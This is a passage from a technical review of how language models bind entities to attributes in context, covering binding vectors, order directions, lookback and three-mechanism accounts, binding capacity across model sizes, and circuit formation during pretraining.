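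The probe got all six facts right in 97 percent of the template texts, 55 percent of the stories and 26 percent of the Spanish texts. When Feng and colleagues asked the model directly, it got all six right in 93 percent of the stories and 40 percent of the Spanish texts. Some of the probe's errors have nothing to do with binding, since the food classifier alone found the right foods in only 58 percent of the Spanish texts. With a random subspace of the same size, the probe never got all six facts right. The binding vectors therefore appear in ordinary prose, which the 2023 study had not tested.

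The probe can also identify the facts correctly when the model answers wrongly. When Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the template texts, the model's answers gave all six facts correctly in only 7 percent of cases, compared with 98 percent for the probe. They also trained a copy of the model to give false answers to questions about Spanish texts. Its answers had no overlap with the true facts, but the probe's average overlap was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

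The order of the names and countries affected the probe, but longer gaps between a name and its country did not. Some test texts name Alice and Bob together, then say where "the latter" lives before saying where "the former" does, so the countries appear in the opposite order to the names. The probe got 44 percent of these texts fully right. Binding at random would have got 25 percent right and following order alone would have got none, so the subspace seems to carry both the order and the actual pairing. The low score may reflect a weakness in the model rather than the probe, because the model's own answers were also badly wrong on a similar text with reversed order.

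Feng and colleagues report mostly similar results for Llama-2-13b-chat. Both of their models descend from Llama 2, so the results strengthen the evidence about LLaMA models but add none from an independent model family.

*Legible Failures* by Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) covers a wider set of 16 models, including several sizes of Pythia, with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. Each text assigns eight duties to eight entities, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the entities. For the 14 models with enough errors to analyse, a linear probe on the model's state at the end of the question recovered the right duty in about 32 percent of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. Pushing that state towards the duty the probe had found raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average. The probe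 reads the duty itself and not a label, so these results don't show that the models use binding vectors. But they suggest that a model's accuracy can understate how well it has bound the pairs, which matters when comparing small models with large ones.

### Tests in other model families

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025) repeated the 2023 tests on images in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*. Their model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, combines an image encoder with Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. It receives an image of two objects, such as a green sphere and a red cube, and a statement that the green object contains item P. To answer what the sphere contains, the model has to connect a region of the image with a letter in the text. Saravanan and colleagues computed the difference vectors from shapes, colours and letters that do not occur in the test.

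Accuracy was 1.00 before any change and at most 0.05 after a swap at only the objects or only the letters. After a swap at both, it was 1.00 for one object and 0.95 for the other. Random vectors had no effect. These results are close to those for LLaMA-30b, though this model comes from another developer and the entities are not words. But the objects were always in the same two places in the image, so the difference vector may partly represent location. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that models of this type use image locations to track which features go together.

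In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) looked for the comparison of labels inside attention heads, where Feng and Steinhardt had guessed it would be. They gave two Gemma models and two Llama 3 models a text in which three boxes each hold an object and two of the boxes swap contents, then asked what one of them now contains. In all four models, they found that the original labels stay in place after the swap. To answer the question, the model works out which box's old label to use and retrieves the object that carries it.

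An attention head compares a query vector from the position where the model is about to answer with key vectors from earlier positions. Oh and Demberg shifted the label in the query, in the keys, or in both. If the head matches labels, either shift alone should move its attention to the other pair, and the two together should cancel out, as in Feng and Steinhardt's double swap. The table gives the change in the logarithm of the attention ratio, where positive values mean that attention moved towards the other pair.

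| Model | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted | Random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma 2 9B behaves as the matching account predicts. Gemma 3 12B shows the same pattern, but too weakly to add much evidence. In the Llama models, only the keys seem to matter, and the two shifts don't cancel. Oh and Demberg conclude that the families share a strategy but differ in how their attention heads implement it. They also note that average differences would miss a label stored nonlinearly, so the Llama queries may still contain one.

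The additive hypothesis has trouble with a word that belongs to two pairs. In "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", the word "food" would need both Alice's label and Bob's. Adding both vectors might not help, because the geometry experiment suggests that a mixture of labels can act as a new label. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested sentences like this in *Slot Machines* and found that open-weight models, including the very large Qwen3-235B, performed close to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got them right, and Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these newer models may have developed a more sophisticated way of binding.

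## What models use to look up a bound item: order, matching words and direct pointers

The binding vectors in LLaMA and Pythia mark which pair a word belongs to, but Feng and Steinhardt did not establish what the mark encodes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in the residual stream that encodes a pair's place in the list. Moving a state along this direction changes which pair the model uses.

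### A direction for place in the list

Dai and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B texts with seven item-box pairs, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", followed by "Box Z contains the". They took the state at the box's letter in the final phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the states lined up along one direction in the order the boxes appeared in the list, regardless of their letters.

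To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues shifted the state at "Z" along it in equal steps. In one text, the seven boxes held coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order, and the right answer was coffee. The model's answer was "stone" after one step and "map" after two. It was still "map" after the third step, then became "string", "watch" and "meat" over the next three, skipping "coat". They explain that each place in the list covers a range of values, so a fixed step can stay inside one range or jump over the next.

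The intervention also worked in Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a model fine-tuned on code. In Float-7B it changed the answers' scores about twice as much as in Llama 2, and Dai and colleagues suggest that code training makes the model more sensitive to order. However, they multiplied the shift by 5 in Float-7B and by 3 in Llama 2, so the larger multiplier may explain the difference.

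### Why place in the list is not token position

This result is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that LLaMA's answers hardly change when two names swap positions. Feng and Steinhardt changed only the names' positions among all the tokens in the text, so any labels already in the states for their order in the list of pairs stayed there.

Dai and colleagues separated place in the list from token position by adding words. Putting "I will find out that" before the list moves every pair to a later token position without changing the order of the pairs. The value along their direction correlated strongly with place in the list and almost not at all with the length of the added phrase. They also inserted a long run of "ah, ah" between the first and second pairs. If a step along the direction meant a fixed number of tokens, a step from the first box would now land on an "ah", but the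 model still answered with the second pair's object.

The direction does not encode whether the text links two words. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts to say that the apple, the bell and the boxes were "scattered around", each object's value along the direction still correlated strongly with that of the box in the same position. Something else in the model must encode that the apple is in the box.

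Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested whether models track the order of names or the order of facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Zhou compared the model's state after a question about someone like Carol with the average states for each place in the list. In Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the state was closer to the average for the fact's place than for the name's place in at least 96 percent of cases. In Qwen, a mean intervention based on the order of facts produced the predicted answer in 65 percent of cases, while one based on the order of names never did. The fact-order intervention worked much less often in Llama.

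### Lookbacks

An order label alone does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this process using stories where two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds.

Prakash and colleagues describe a pattern called a lookback, in which the model copies one piece of information to two positions. One copy, the address, sits beside content that the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position where the model needs that content. An attention head at that position finds the address that matches the pointer and copies the payload over. They suggest that this suits a model that processes text from left to right, because it can leave addresses beside anything that might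 matter before the question appears.

In Llama-3-70B, the model answers with two lookbacks in a row:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the states at the character and the container hold order labels, such as "first character".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the state at the drink holds copies of these labels as an address. Its payload is the drink's own order label.
3. The question supplies pointers to the character and the container. The model matches them to the address and retrieves the drink's order label, which the last position holds in layers 34 to 52.
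4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that label as a new pointer and retrieves the drink itself.

An interchange intervention at the last position distinguishes the label from the drink. Suppose the original story gives Bob's beer first and Carla's coffee second, and the question is about Carla's drink. A second story puts Carla first and uses new drinks, so the answer to the same question is tea. When Prakash and colleagues copied the last position's state from the second story into the original after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the copied state must have encoded "the first drink". If it had encoded Carla's name, the model would have answered "coffee".

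Prakash and colleagues report the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. They also found another lookback that the model uses when the text says one character can see the other's actions. All of these stories have only two characters, so the results don't cover characters in the middle of a longer list.

### Three ways to find an item

Gur-Arieh and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested longer lists and found that order alone does not explain how models look up a bound item. They distinguish three mechanisms, which can be illustrated with the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and the question "What does Tim love?"

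The positional mechanism uses Tim's position in the fourth group to retrieve the food from that group. The lexical mechanism, which is induction, carries the word "Tim" to the end of the question and retrieves the food that the model stored with Tim. The reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to "tea" itself, a pointer the model picked up earlier through "Tim".

The reflexive mechanism is useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?" Attention runs only from left to right, so the state at "Tim" contains nothing about "tea", and the model can't find "Tim" by searching for a position marked "tea". The model forms a pointer at "Tim" that refers to Tim and copies it forward to "tea". When "tea" comes up again in the question, attention fetches the pointer from the first "tea" and passes it to the last position, where the model follows it back to "Tim". The positional mechanism can also answer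 this question, because both words have a place in the list, so the model needs the reflexive mechanism only where order is too imprecise to pick out one group.

Experiments that block attention between particular positions support this account. In Gemma 2 2B, the reflexive route needs the queried word to attend to its earlier occurrence. Blocking attention from the queried word to that occurrence and to the token after it in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6 percent. The lexical route should not need this attention, because the question already contains the word to match. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the queried word to every item in the list, the model still answered 90 percent of lexical-route questions correctly.

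### The four-group test

To see which mechanism a model uses, Gur-Arieh and colleagues pair the original text, which asks about Tim, with a rearranged one: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They run the model on the rearranged text and copy its state at the last position into the run on the original. They take this state from the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

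| If the copied state carries | Mechanism | The model answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "the second group" | positional | jam, from the second group of the original |
| the word "Ann" | lexical | ale, which Ann loves in the original |
| a pointer to "pie" | reflexive | pie |
| nothing the model uses | none | tea, as before |

The reflexive prediction doesn't settle whether the copied state contains a pointer, because pie is also the right answer to the rearranged text and the state might contain that finished answer instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" in the rearranged text with "cod", a word the original doesn't contain. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the same state as before, but it did when they copied the state from one layer later, after retrieval. This shows that the model can name a food missing from the original list, so the earlier state must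 hold a pointer that has nothing to point to in the original.

### What happens in a list of twenty

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran this test on lists of 20 groups in nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters: three sizes of Gemma 2, four of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3.1. They wrote ten tasks on subjects such as musicians, laboratory experiments and objects in boxes. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten tasks and the other seven models on two.

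When the copied state pointed to the first or last group, the answer depended almost entirely on order. In the middle of the list, order accounted for only about 20 percent of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the answers that fit none of the three mechanisms came from groups near the one order predicted, so the order signal seems to be imprecise in the middle rather than absent.

Zhou gives a geometric reason for the blurring. In lists of up to eight facts, the average states for successive places get closer together toward the end of the list. The farther a place was from its nearest neighbour, the more often a mean intervention reached it, and this distance explained 82 percent of the variation within models.

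Where order is unreliable, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensate. Most of the groups have three items, such as a musician, a style and an instrument. When the answer is the first item, the model mainly uses the reflexive mechanism, as expected from left-to-right attention. It uses both mechanisms for the middle item and mainly the lexical one for the last.

Longer lists are also longer texts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler sentences until all had the same length. The pattern still depended mostly on the number of groups. But with 10,000 tokens of padding between the groups, the lexical mechanism was weaker and the order signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

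### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts a score for the item in each group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. N is a bell curve centred on group p, with a width σ that changes with p, so the positional term also gives some support to neighbouring groups. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each support a single group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights and the width to the results of interventions.

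On Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's own probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The "95% agreement" in the paper's abstract is this similarity between two probability distributions, not the percentage of answers the formula gets right. On the same scale, giving every group an equal chance scores 0.50, and the older view that the model simply retrieves from group p scores 0.44. The formula predicts averages over 150 interventions for each combination of p, l and r, which are smoother than the model's behaviour on a single prompt.

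Removing the reflexive term lowered agreement to 0.69 for questions about the first item in a group, but only to 0.92 for the last. Removing the lexical term lowered it to 0.75 for the last item and barely changed it for the first. With a positional term that lacked the spread, agreement was about 0.85.

### What stays the same and what varies

All nine models follow the same general pattern. Order matters most at the ends of the list, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms matter more in the middle, and stray answers cluster around the position that order indicates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take this as evidence of a universal strategy.

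The layer at which a model moves from pointers to the answer differs between models, but each model uses the same layer across tasks. Models with the same three mechanisms can also rely on them to very different degrees. In the Qwen models, order becomes more effective as size increases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also fitted their formula to Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored between 0.92 and 0.95. In that model, removing the reflexive term for questions about the first item reduced agreement on the music task only to 0.86, compared with 0.69 in Gemma. Nobody has fitted the formula to the larger models in the study, so the evidence that they use the same mixture is that their results have a similar shape.

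### Several relations for each entity

In these lists, position is enough to identify a pair or group. But if the text says that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, each person has two cities, and the model also has to identify which relation the question is about.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B represent such texts on a rough grid. They fitted a regression that uses the state at each city to predict two numbers: the person's place and the relation's place in the order the text introduces them. The regression needed only two to five dimensions. Berlin, for example, belongs to the second person and the second relation, so its state lies in cell (2, 2).

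When they moved Berlin's state across the grid, the model's score for "Berlin" was highest inside Berlin's own cell and fell gradually outside it. Disturbing the states along the grid lowered accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect. Shifting the person or the relation in the question to the next index raised the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell.

The grid extends the positional mechanism from one coordinate to two, but it doesn't only record order. Relations with similar meanings, such as working as a writer and serving as a doctor, lie close together on it. The grid also remained when Dai and colleagues shuffled the later people's attributes, so it doesn't simply follow word order.

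Dai and colleagues asked questions of the form "Given that Sean goes with Perm, what does Jose go with?" because a direct question would let the model match words from the text, as an induction head does. Their experiments therefore show that the grid controls the answer when word matching is difficult. They don't measure how much the model uses the grid for an ordinary question, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues would expect the lexical mechanism to contribute.

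### When an entity's state changes

A text can also change a pairing after stating it. In one example from Oh and Demberg's box-swapping task, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then R and S swap contents. The models keep the original labels and apply the swap only when they answer.

Oh and Demberg inferred this from interchange interventions. Information about the sock goes directly from its first mention to the last position, while information about the boxes passes through the sentence about the swap. They also replaced the state at the end of that sentence with one from a text with a different arrangement. This affected only the box the question referred to, though it should have changed the answers about all three boxes if the state held a complete updated record of them. Replacing the state at the last position had a stronger effect and worked for all three.

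Oh and Demberg then searched for the attention heads responsible. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the whole model and 0.34 for random sets of the same size. One group of these heads determines where the model attends. When this group was given the attention pattern from a text whose answer lay in the first pair, the score of the rabbit, the first object in the original text, rose by 6.79. When the other text had new objects but its answer lay in the same place, the score of its new object rose by only 0.26, so these heads pass on a location rather than the object found there.

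Similar circuits, containing between 4 and 11 percent of the heads, kept at least 84 percent of the full model's accuracy in Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the corresponding group did not clearly control where the model looked.

This circuit is a lookback with one more step, which replaces R's label with S's before the model fetches the object. It fits the positional part of the three-part account. The evidence for it can't confirm or rule out the other two parts, because Oh and Demberg estimated the labels by averaging over texts with random words, which removes any signal tied to a particular word.

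### Newer families and the effect of positional encoding

All nine models in the Gur-Arieh study use rotary position embeddings in every layer. Many newer models don't, or use them differently from layer to layer. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the four-way test on 22 models from eight families, again with 20 groups, using 29 versions of the ten tasks.

The thirteen Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models apply rotary embeddings the same way in every layer. The other nine models are hybrids. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 use different rotation settings in layers that attend only to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text, while SmolLM3 and Command R7B have some layers with no positional encoding.

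Both groups used the same three mechanisms, but in different proportions. Enouen and Galhotra divide the number of positional answers by the combined number of lexical and reflexive answers. This ratio was at least 0.59 in every uniform model and at most 0.53 in every hybrid. Order's share of the classified answers ranged from 22 percent in the smallest Gemma 4 to 65 percent in Qwen2.5-72B. Order accounted for more answers than either of the other mechanisms in every uniform model, but in none of the hybrids.

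The gap between 0.53 and 0.59 is small, and the families also differ in data, size and training. Enouen and Galhotra therefore examined three 665-million-parameter models that another group had trained with the same settings except for attention and positional encoding. The table shows the models' results on the boxes task after training on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. The remaining answers fitted none of the mechanisms.

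| Design | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every layer sees the whole text, rotary embeddings throughout | 17.6% | 56.6% | 1.6% |
| Half the layers see only nearby tokens, rotary embeddings throughout | 19.4% | 46.6% | 2.1% |
| Half the layers see only nearby tokens, no positional encoding in the others | 10.0% | 68.6% | 1.4% |

Removing positional encoding from the layers that attend to the whole text weakened the positional mechanism, but limiting the attention range of some layers did not. The pattern was similar after further training on longer texts. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that a model learns to depend more on matching words when it finds order labels harder to form. Consistent with this, a linear probe identified an item's place in the list from 94.8 percent of the states in the first design but only 82.7 percent in the third, while it identified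 the matching word about 99 percent of the time in both.

This is good evidence that positional encoding affects the mixture, but with only one model of each design, we can't tell how much the proportions vary by chance. Even the model with rotary embeddings throughout relied mainly on word matching in the boxes task, partly because the task favours it.

The mixture seems to affect what a model gets wrong. Enouen and Galhotra gave the three small models four keys, each made of four words, and asked for the value of one key. When the keys had no words in common, the first design was right 97.0 percent of the time and the third 88.2 percent. When they had two words in common, the first design's accuracy fell to 84.6 percent and the third's to 57.4 percent. But the third design did far better when it had to return several values and didn't have to choose between similar keys.

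Zhou's results complicate the division between uniform and hybrid models. With four facts, a mean intervention on order produced the predicted answer in 84 percent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54 percent in Gemma 3 4B and 36 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 3 is a hybrid and Llama 3.1 is not, so Enouen and Galhotra's ratios would rank Llama above Gemma. But Zhou's interventions measure how well a model responds to order, whereas the four-way test measures which mechanism determines the answer when all three are available. Zhou's interventions carry an order signal into a text with new names, where a word or pointer from the old text would have nothing to match. A hybrid can respond well to order in a short list and still depend mainly on words in a list of twenty.

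## How binding varies with model size, training recipe and training stage

Two models can look up a bound item in the same way and still differ in how many pairs they can keep apart. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures this number in open-weight models with up to 12 billion parameters. The number depends on size in one comparison and seems to depend more on the training recipe in another.

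### Capacity and parameter count

Each text lists K entities with one duty each and ends with a question about one entity's duty. A block of filler tokens can separate the list from the question. An answer is correct if the model scores that entity's duty above every other duty in the pool, so random guessing is correct 4 percent of the time.

Recall falls gradually as K grows. To compare models, Ravulapalli and Chadha rescale each model's recall p(K):

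r(K) = (p(K) − b) / (p(1) − b)

Here b is chance recall, so r is 1 for a single pair and 0 when recall is at chance. Binding capacity is the load at which r falls to one half. For example, a model that recalls a single pair 96 percent of the time reaches its capacity when recall falls to 50 percent. K50 estimates this load from a smooth curve through recall at many loads, while k* estimates it as the smallest tested load at which r is below one half.

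For K50, they tested twelve models with up to 3 billion parameters on lists of up to 64 pairs. Across eleven of them, capacity roughly followed

K50 = c · N^0.82

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies capacity by 2^0.82, or about 1.8, and ten times the parameters gives about 6.6 times the capacity. The fit has an R² of 0.73, so size accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the logarithm of capacity. But the eleven models come from only four families, and resampling whole families gives exponents between 0.67 and 1.25. Doubling the parameters could therefore multiply capacity by anything from 1.6 to 2.4. Ravulapalli and Chadha also found this relationship after looking at the data, so it still needs a test on new models.

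The area under the rescaled curve also rises with size, so the trend doesn't depend on using one half as the threshold. And it isn't mainly due to small models failing the task altogether, since eleven of the twelve models recalled a single pair more than 90 percent of the time. The exception was Pythia-160M, at 59 percent.

However, a higher K50 need not mean that a model can recall more pairs reliably. If the curve for r is logistic in log K with slope β, the load at which r equals q is

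K_q = K50 · ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

The fitted slopes range from 0.5 to 1.8, and models with more capacity tend to have flatter curves. The size law describes only K50, the halfway point, so a model with a higher K50 could still handle fewer pairs at r = 0.75. For example, a hypothetical model with a K50 of 40 and a slope of 0.5 can handle about 4.4 pairs at that level, while one with a K50 of 10 and a slope of 1.8 can handle about 5.4. Ravulapalli and Chadha report no actual reversal of this kind.

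The effect of filler also depends on how capacity is defined. With 256 filler tokens between the list and the question, the typical model kept 54 percent of its capacity when the baseline was single-pair recall without filler, and 96 percent when the baseline was single-pair recall with filler. Most of the apparent loss of capacity was therefore a drop in recall that occurred even with one pair.

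### Older and newer training recipes

The size trend looks very different in a broader sweep of 30 models, for which Ravulapalli and Chadha report only k*. They excluded Pythia-70M because it couldn't reliably recall even one pair. The table shows some of the others, grouped by approximate size. The test could not measure k* above 24.

| Parameters | Older recipes (before 2023) | Newer recipes |
| --- | --- | --- |
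| 0.5 billion | Pythia 3 | Qwen2.5 3 |
| 1.5 billion | Pythia 4, OPT 10 | Qwen2.5 10 |
| 3 billion | Pythia 6 | Qwen2.5 24 or more |
| 7 billion | Pythia 4, OPT 24 or more | Qwen2.5 16, OLMo-2 16, OLMo-1 24 or more |
| 12 billion | Pythia 4 | |

Pythia's capacity stays between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The size law would predict a sixteenfold increase if it held over that range. In Qwen2.5, capacity rises with model size from 3 to 10 to at least 24 pairs, then falls to 16 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Feng and Steinhardt found that swapping labels had a larger effect in larger Pythia models, so the effect of a binding intervention may grow with model size even when capacity does not.

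The median is 3 for the 17 older models and 16 for the 12 newer ones. Ravulapalli and Chadha treat this difference as an association with training recipe, and it remains when they compare families instead of individual models (p = 0.012). But the newer models are also larger. Nine of the 12 have about 7 billion parameters, while 12 of the 17 older ones have fewer than 2 billion. Four of the newer models are versions of the same OLMo-2 model.

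Among models of similar size, the training recipe still seems to matter, but newer recipes aren't reliably better. OPT, which Meta released in 2022, matches Qwen2.5 at about 1.5 billion parameters and reaches the test's limit at 7 billion. OLMoE, a newer model, reaches only 6 on the same test. The clearest difference is between Pythia and several other families, old and new. The families differ in data, tokenizers, optimisers and architectures, so the sweep can't isolate the cause.

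### Why the two measurements seem to disagree

Ravulapalli and Chadha found that training recipe made no detectable difference among the models the size law is based on, once they accounted for size. This is consistent with the sweep, because the size law covers only models of up to 3 billion parameters, and Pythia's capacity also rises in that range, from 3 to 6. The range where Pythia's capacity stays flat is mostly above 3 billion parameters, where nobody has fitted the full curves.

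The fit also had little chance of detecting an effect of recipe, because only three of its eleven models are newer. It excludes a twelfth model, OLMo-2-1B, which is also newer, because that model's recall had not fallen halfway even at 64 pairs. OLMo-2-1B therefore has the highest capacity of the twelve, and excluding it probably makes the newer recipes look weaker than they are.

The two sets of numbers are hard to compare, even for the same model. OPT-1.3B has a k* of 10 in the sweep but a K50 of 38 on the full curve. The three GPT-2 models score 3 in the sweep but failed the single-pair requirement in the later measurement. OLMo-2-1B passes 64 pairs on the curves, but the much larger OLMo-2-7B scores 16 in the sweep. This gap seems more likely to come from different test conditions than from a real advantage for the smaller model. Comparisons within the sweep, or within the set of curves,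 are safer than comparisons between them.

### Recall does not reveal the mechanism

Even perfect recall curves wouldn't show whether two models bind in the same way. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a model that first has to keep a value and then has to find it. If it fails at either step, it guesses. With s the probability of keeping the value and a the probability of finding a kept value, recall is

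p = b + (1 − b) · s · a

Suppose recall is 52 percent and chance is 4 percent, so s · a is 0.5. One model could lose half the values and find all the rest (s = 0.5, a = 1), while another could keep all the values and find only half of them (s = 1, a = 0.5). If this held at every load, the two models would have identical recall curves even though they failed for different reasons.

In *Legible Failures*, an earlier study by the same researchers and a third colleague, a probe could recover the right duty in about a third of the cases that models got wrong. This suggests that the errors are partly due to models failing to find the right duty.

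In seven models, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that an entity's place in the list helped predict whether the model would fail, while the overlap between the entities' vectors added almost nothing to the prediction. This is consistent with order playing a role. However, the wrong answers did not cluster around the right place in the list, whereas they did in the experiments of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The 256 tokens of filler that Ravulapalli and Chadha put before the question might explain the difference. Only an intervention could show whether the models also use different mechanisms.

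### Binding interventions during pretraining

Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Zhou used ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from 5 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens into pretraining, to study when the model starts to represent the order of facts.

Zhou compares the model's state after "What does Alice eat?" with its state after "What does Bob eat?", then swaps the order of the two facts in the text. The difference between the two states should stay the same if they represent the names, but reverse if they represent place in the list, because Bob's fact now comes first. The difference reversed in all fourteen finished models that Zhou tested this way, though more weakly in some than in others.

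In the earliest OLMo-2 checkpoints, the model seemed to organise questions by name. By 42 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the way to the last checkpoint, it organised them by order, though it did not yet answer reliably. A study that examined only checkpoints with high accuracy would therefore date the order signal too late. The full pattern across layers formed much later than this signal.

These results cover one model and one part of the solution. Nobody seems to have tracked Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors, or the mixture of positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, through pretraining in several model families. Ravulapalli and Chadha report a related change in Pythia-1.4B, where the share of variation in entity-token states explained by position in the list rose from 15 to 99 percent over pretraining. But they didn't measure how this variation affects the model's answers,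 and a few extremely large activations can dominate measurements of variation.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies a task close to binding. The prompt labels sentences with arbitrary words, for example "foo" after pleasant experiences and "bar" after complaints, and the model must label a new sentence at the end. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the state at its label. Later, about ninety heads find labels whose stored class matches that of the new sentence and copy them. This resembles induction, except that the stored key is a class of sentence rather than a particular token.

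Gao and Gao found that, across OLMo-2 checkpoints, the ability to copy labels appeared first and retrieval by class appeared last. The 7-billion-parameter model could do this by 630 billion training tokens, while the 1-billion-parameter model never learned to retrieve by class. Pythia-1.4B performed at chance on the task. So a model can have heads that copy earlier tokens but be unable to retrieve the right one by a more abstract key, and whether it learns to can depend on its size.

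Interventions on checkpoints need a control, because a flexible method can find structure that training didn't create. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) applied interchange interventions to Pythia checkpoints on a task about names. Its method trains a map between the model's states and the steps of a proposed algorithm. Even with an untrained Pythia-31M, the map's error fell suddenly after the map had trained for about 6,000 steps. A good fit at an early checkpoint may therefore come from the map and not the model. A mean intervention is less prone to this problem because it only subtracts averages.

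### When circuits form in Pythia

The broadest study of circuits during pretraining compares models of different sizes but doesn't test binding. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 154 checkpoints of each model over 300 billion tokens. A circuit is a small set of components that can do a task when the rest of the network receives misleading input.

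One of the four tasks is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit for this task includes induction heads, as well as heads that reduce attention to the repeated name and name-mover heads that copy the remaining name to the output. The other tasks concern pronouns, verb agreement and choosing a later year.

In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models improved on the John and Mary task or just before. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any sooner. On the John and Mary task, the learning curves of the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models were closer to that of the 160-million-parameter model than to those of the sizes in between.

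The heads changed over training, but the procedure stayed much the same. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped acting as one at 30 billion, but other heads took over and performance didn't fall. To check the procedure, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step's effect came from the expected kind of head. The shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the last step, and they didn't shift suddenly later in training. Circuits differed slightly between model sizes. For example, the smallest circuit had no heads that detect repeated tokens.

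This is evidence that models can share an algorithm while using different components. But all the Pythia models saw the same data in the same order. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn common patterns first, which would explain the shared timing without a general rule about how many training tokens it takes to form a circuit. They also warn that the results may differ for harder tasks, which small models can't solve and which allow more possible algorithms.

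### Induction heads in other families

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared Pythia 1B with two models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu gave all three models random sequences in which a pair of tokens A B appears and A later returns, then measured the ratio of each head's attention to B to the attention B would get if the head spread its attention evenly. A head with a ratio of at least 50 counts as an induction head. For previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, the table uses a ratio of at least 30.

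| Model | Three induction heads by | Thirty previous-token heads by | Length of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 117 billion | 3.0 trillion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 20 billion | 5.1 trillion |

These are the first checkpoints in the sample that met each condition, so the heads may have formed earlier. This matters most for OLMoE, whose first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens. For Pythia, the previous checkpoint in the sample is at 1 billion tokens, which is compatible with the figure of about 2 billion that Tigges and colleagues found.

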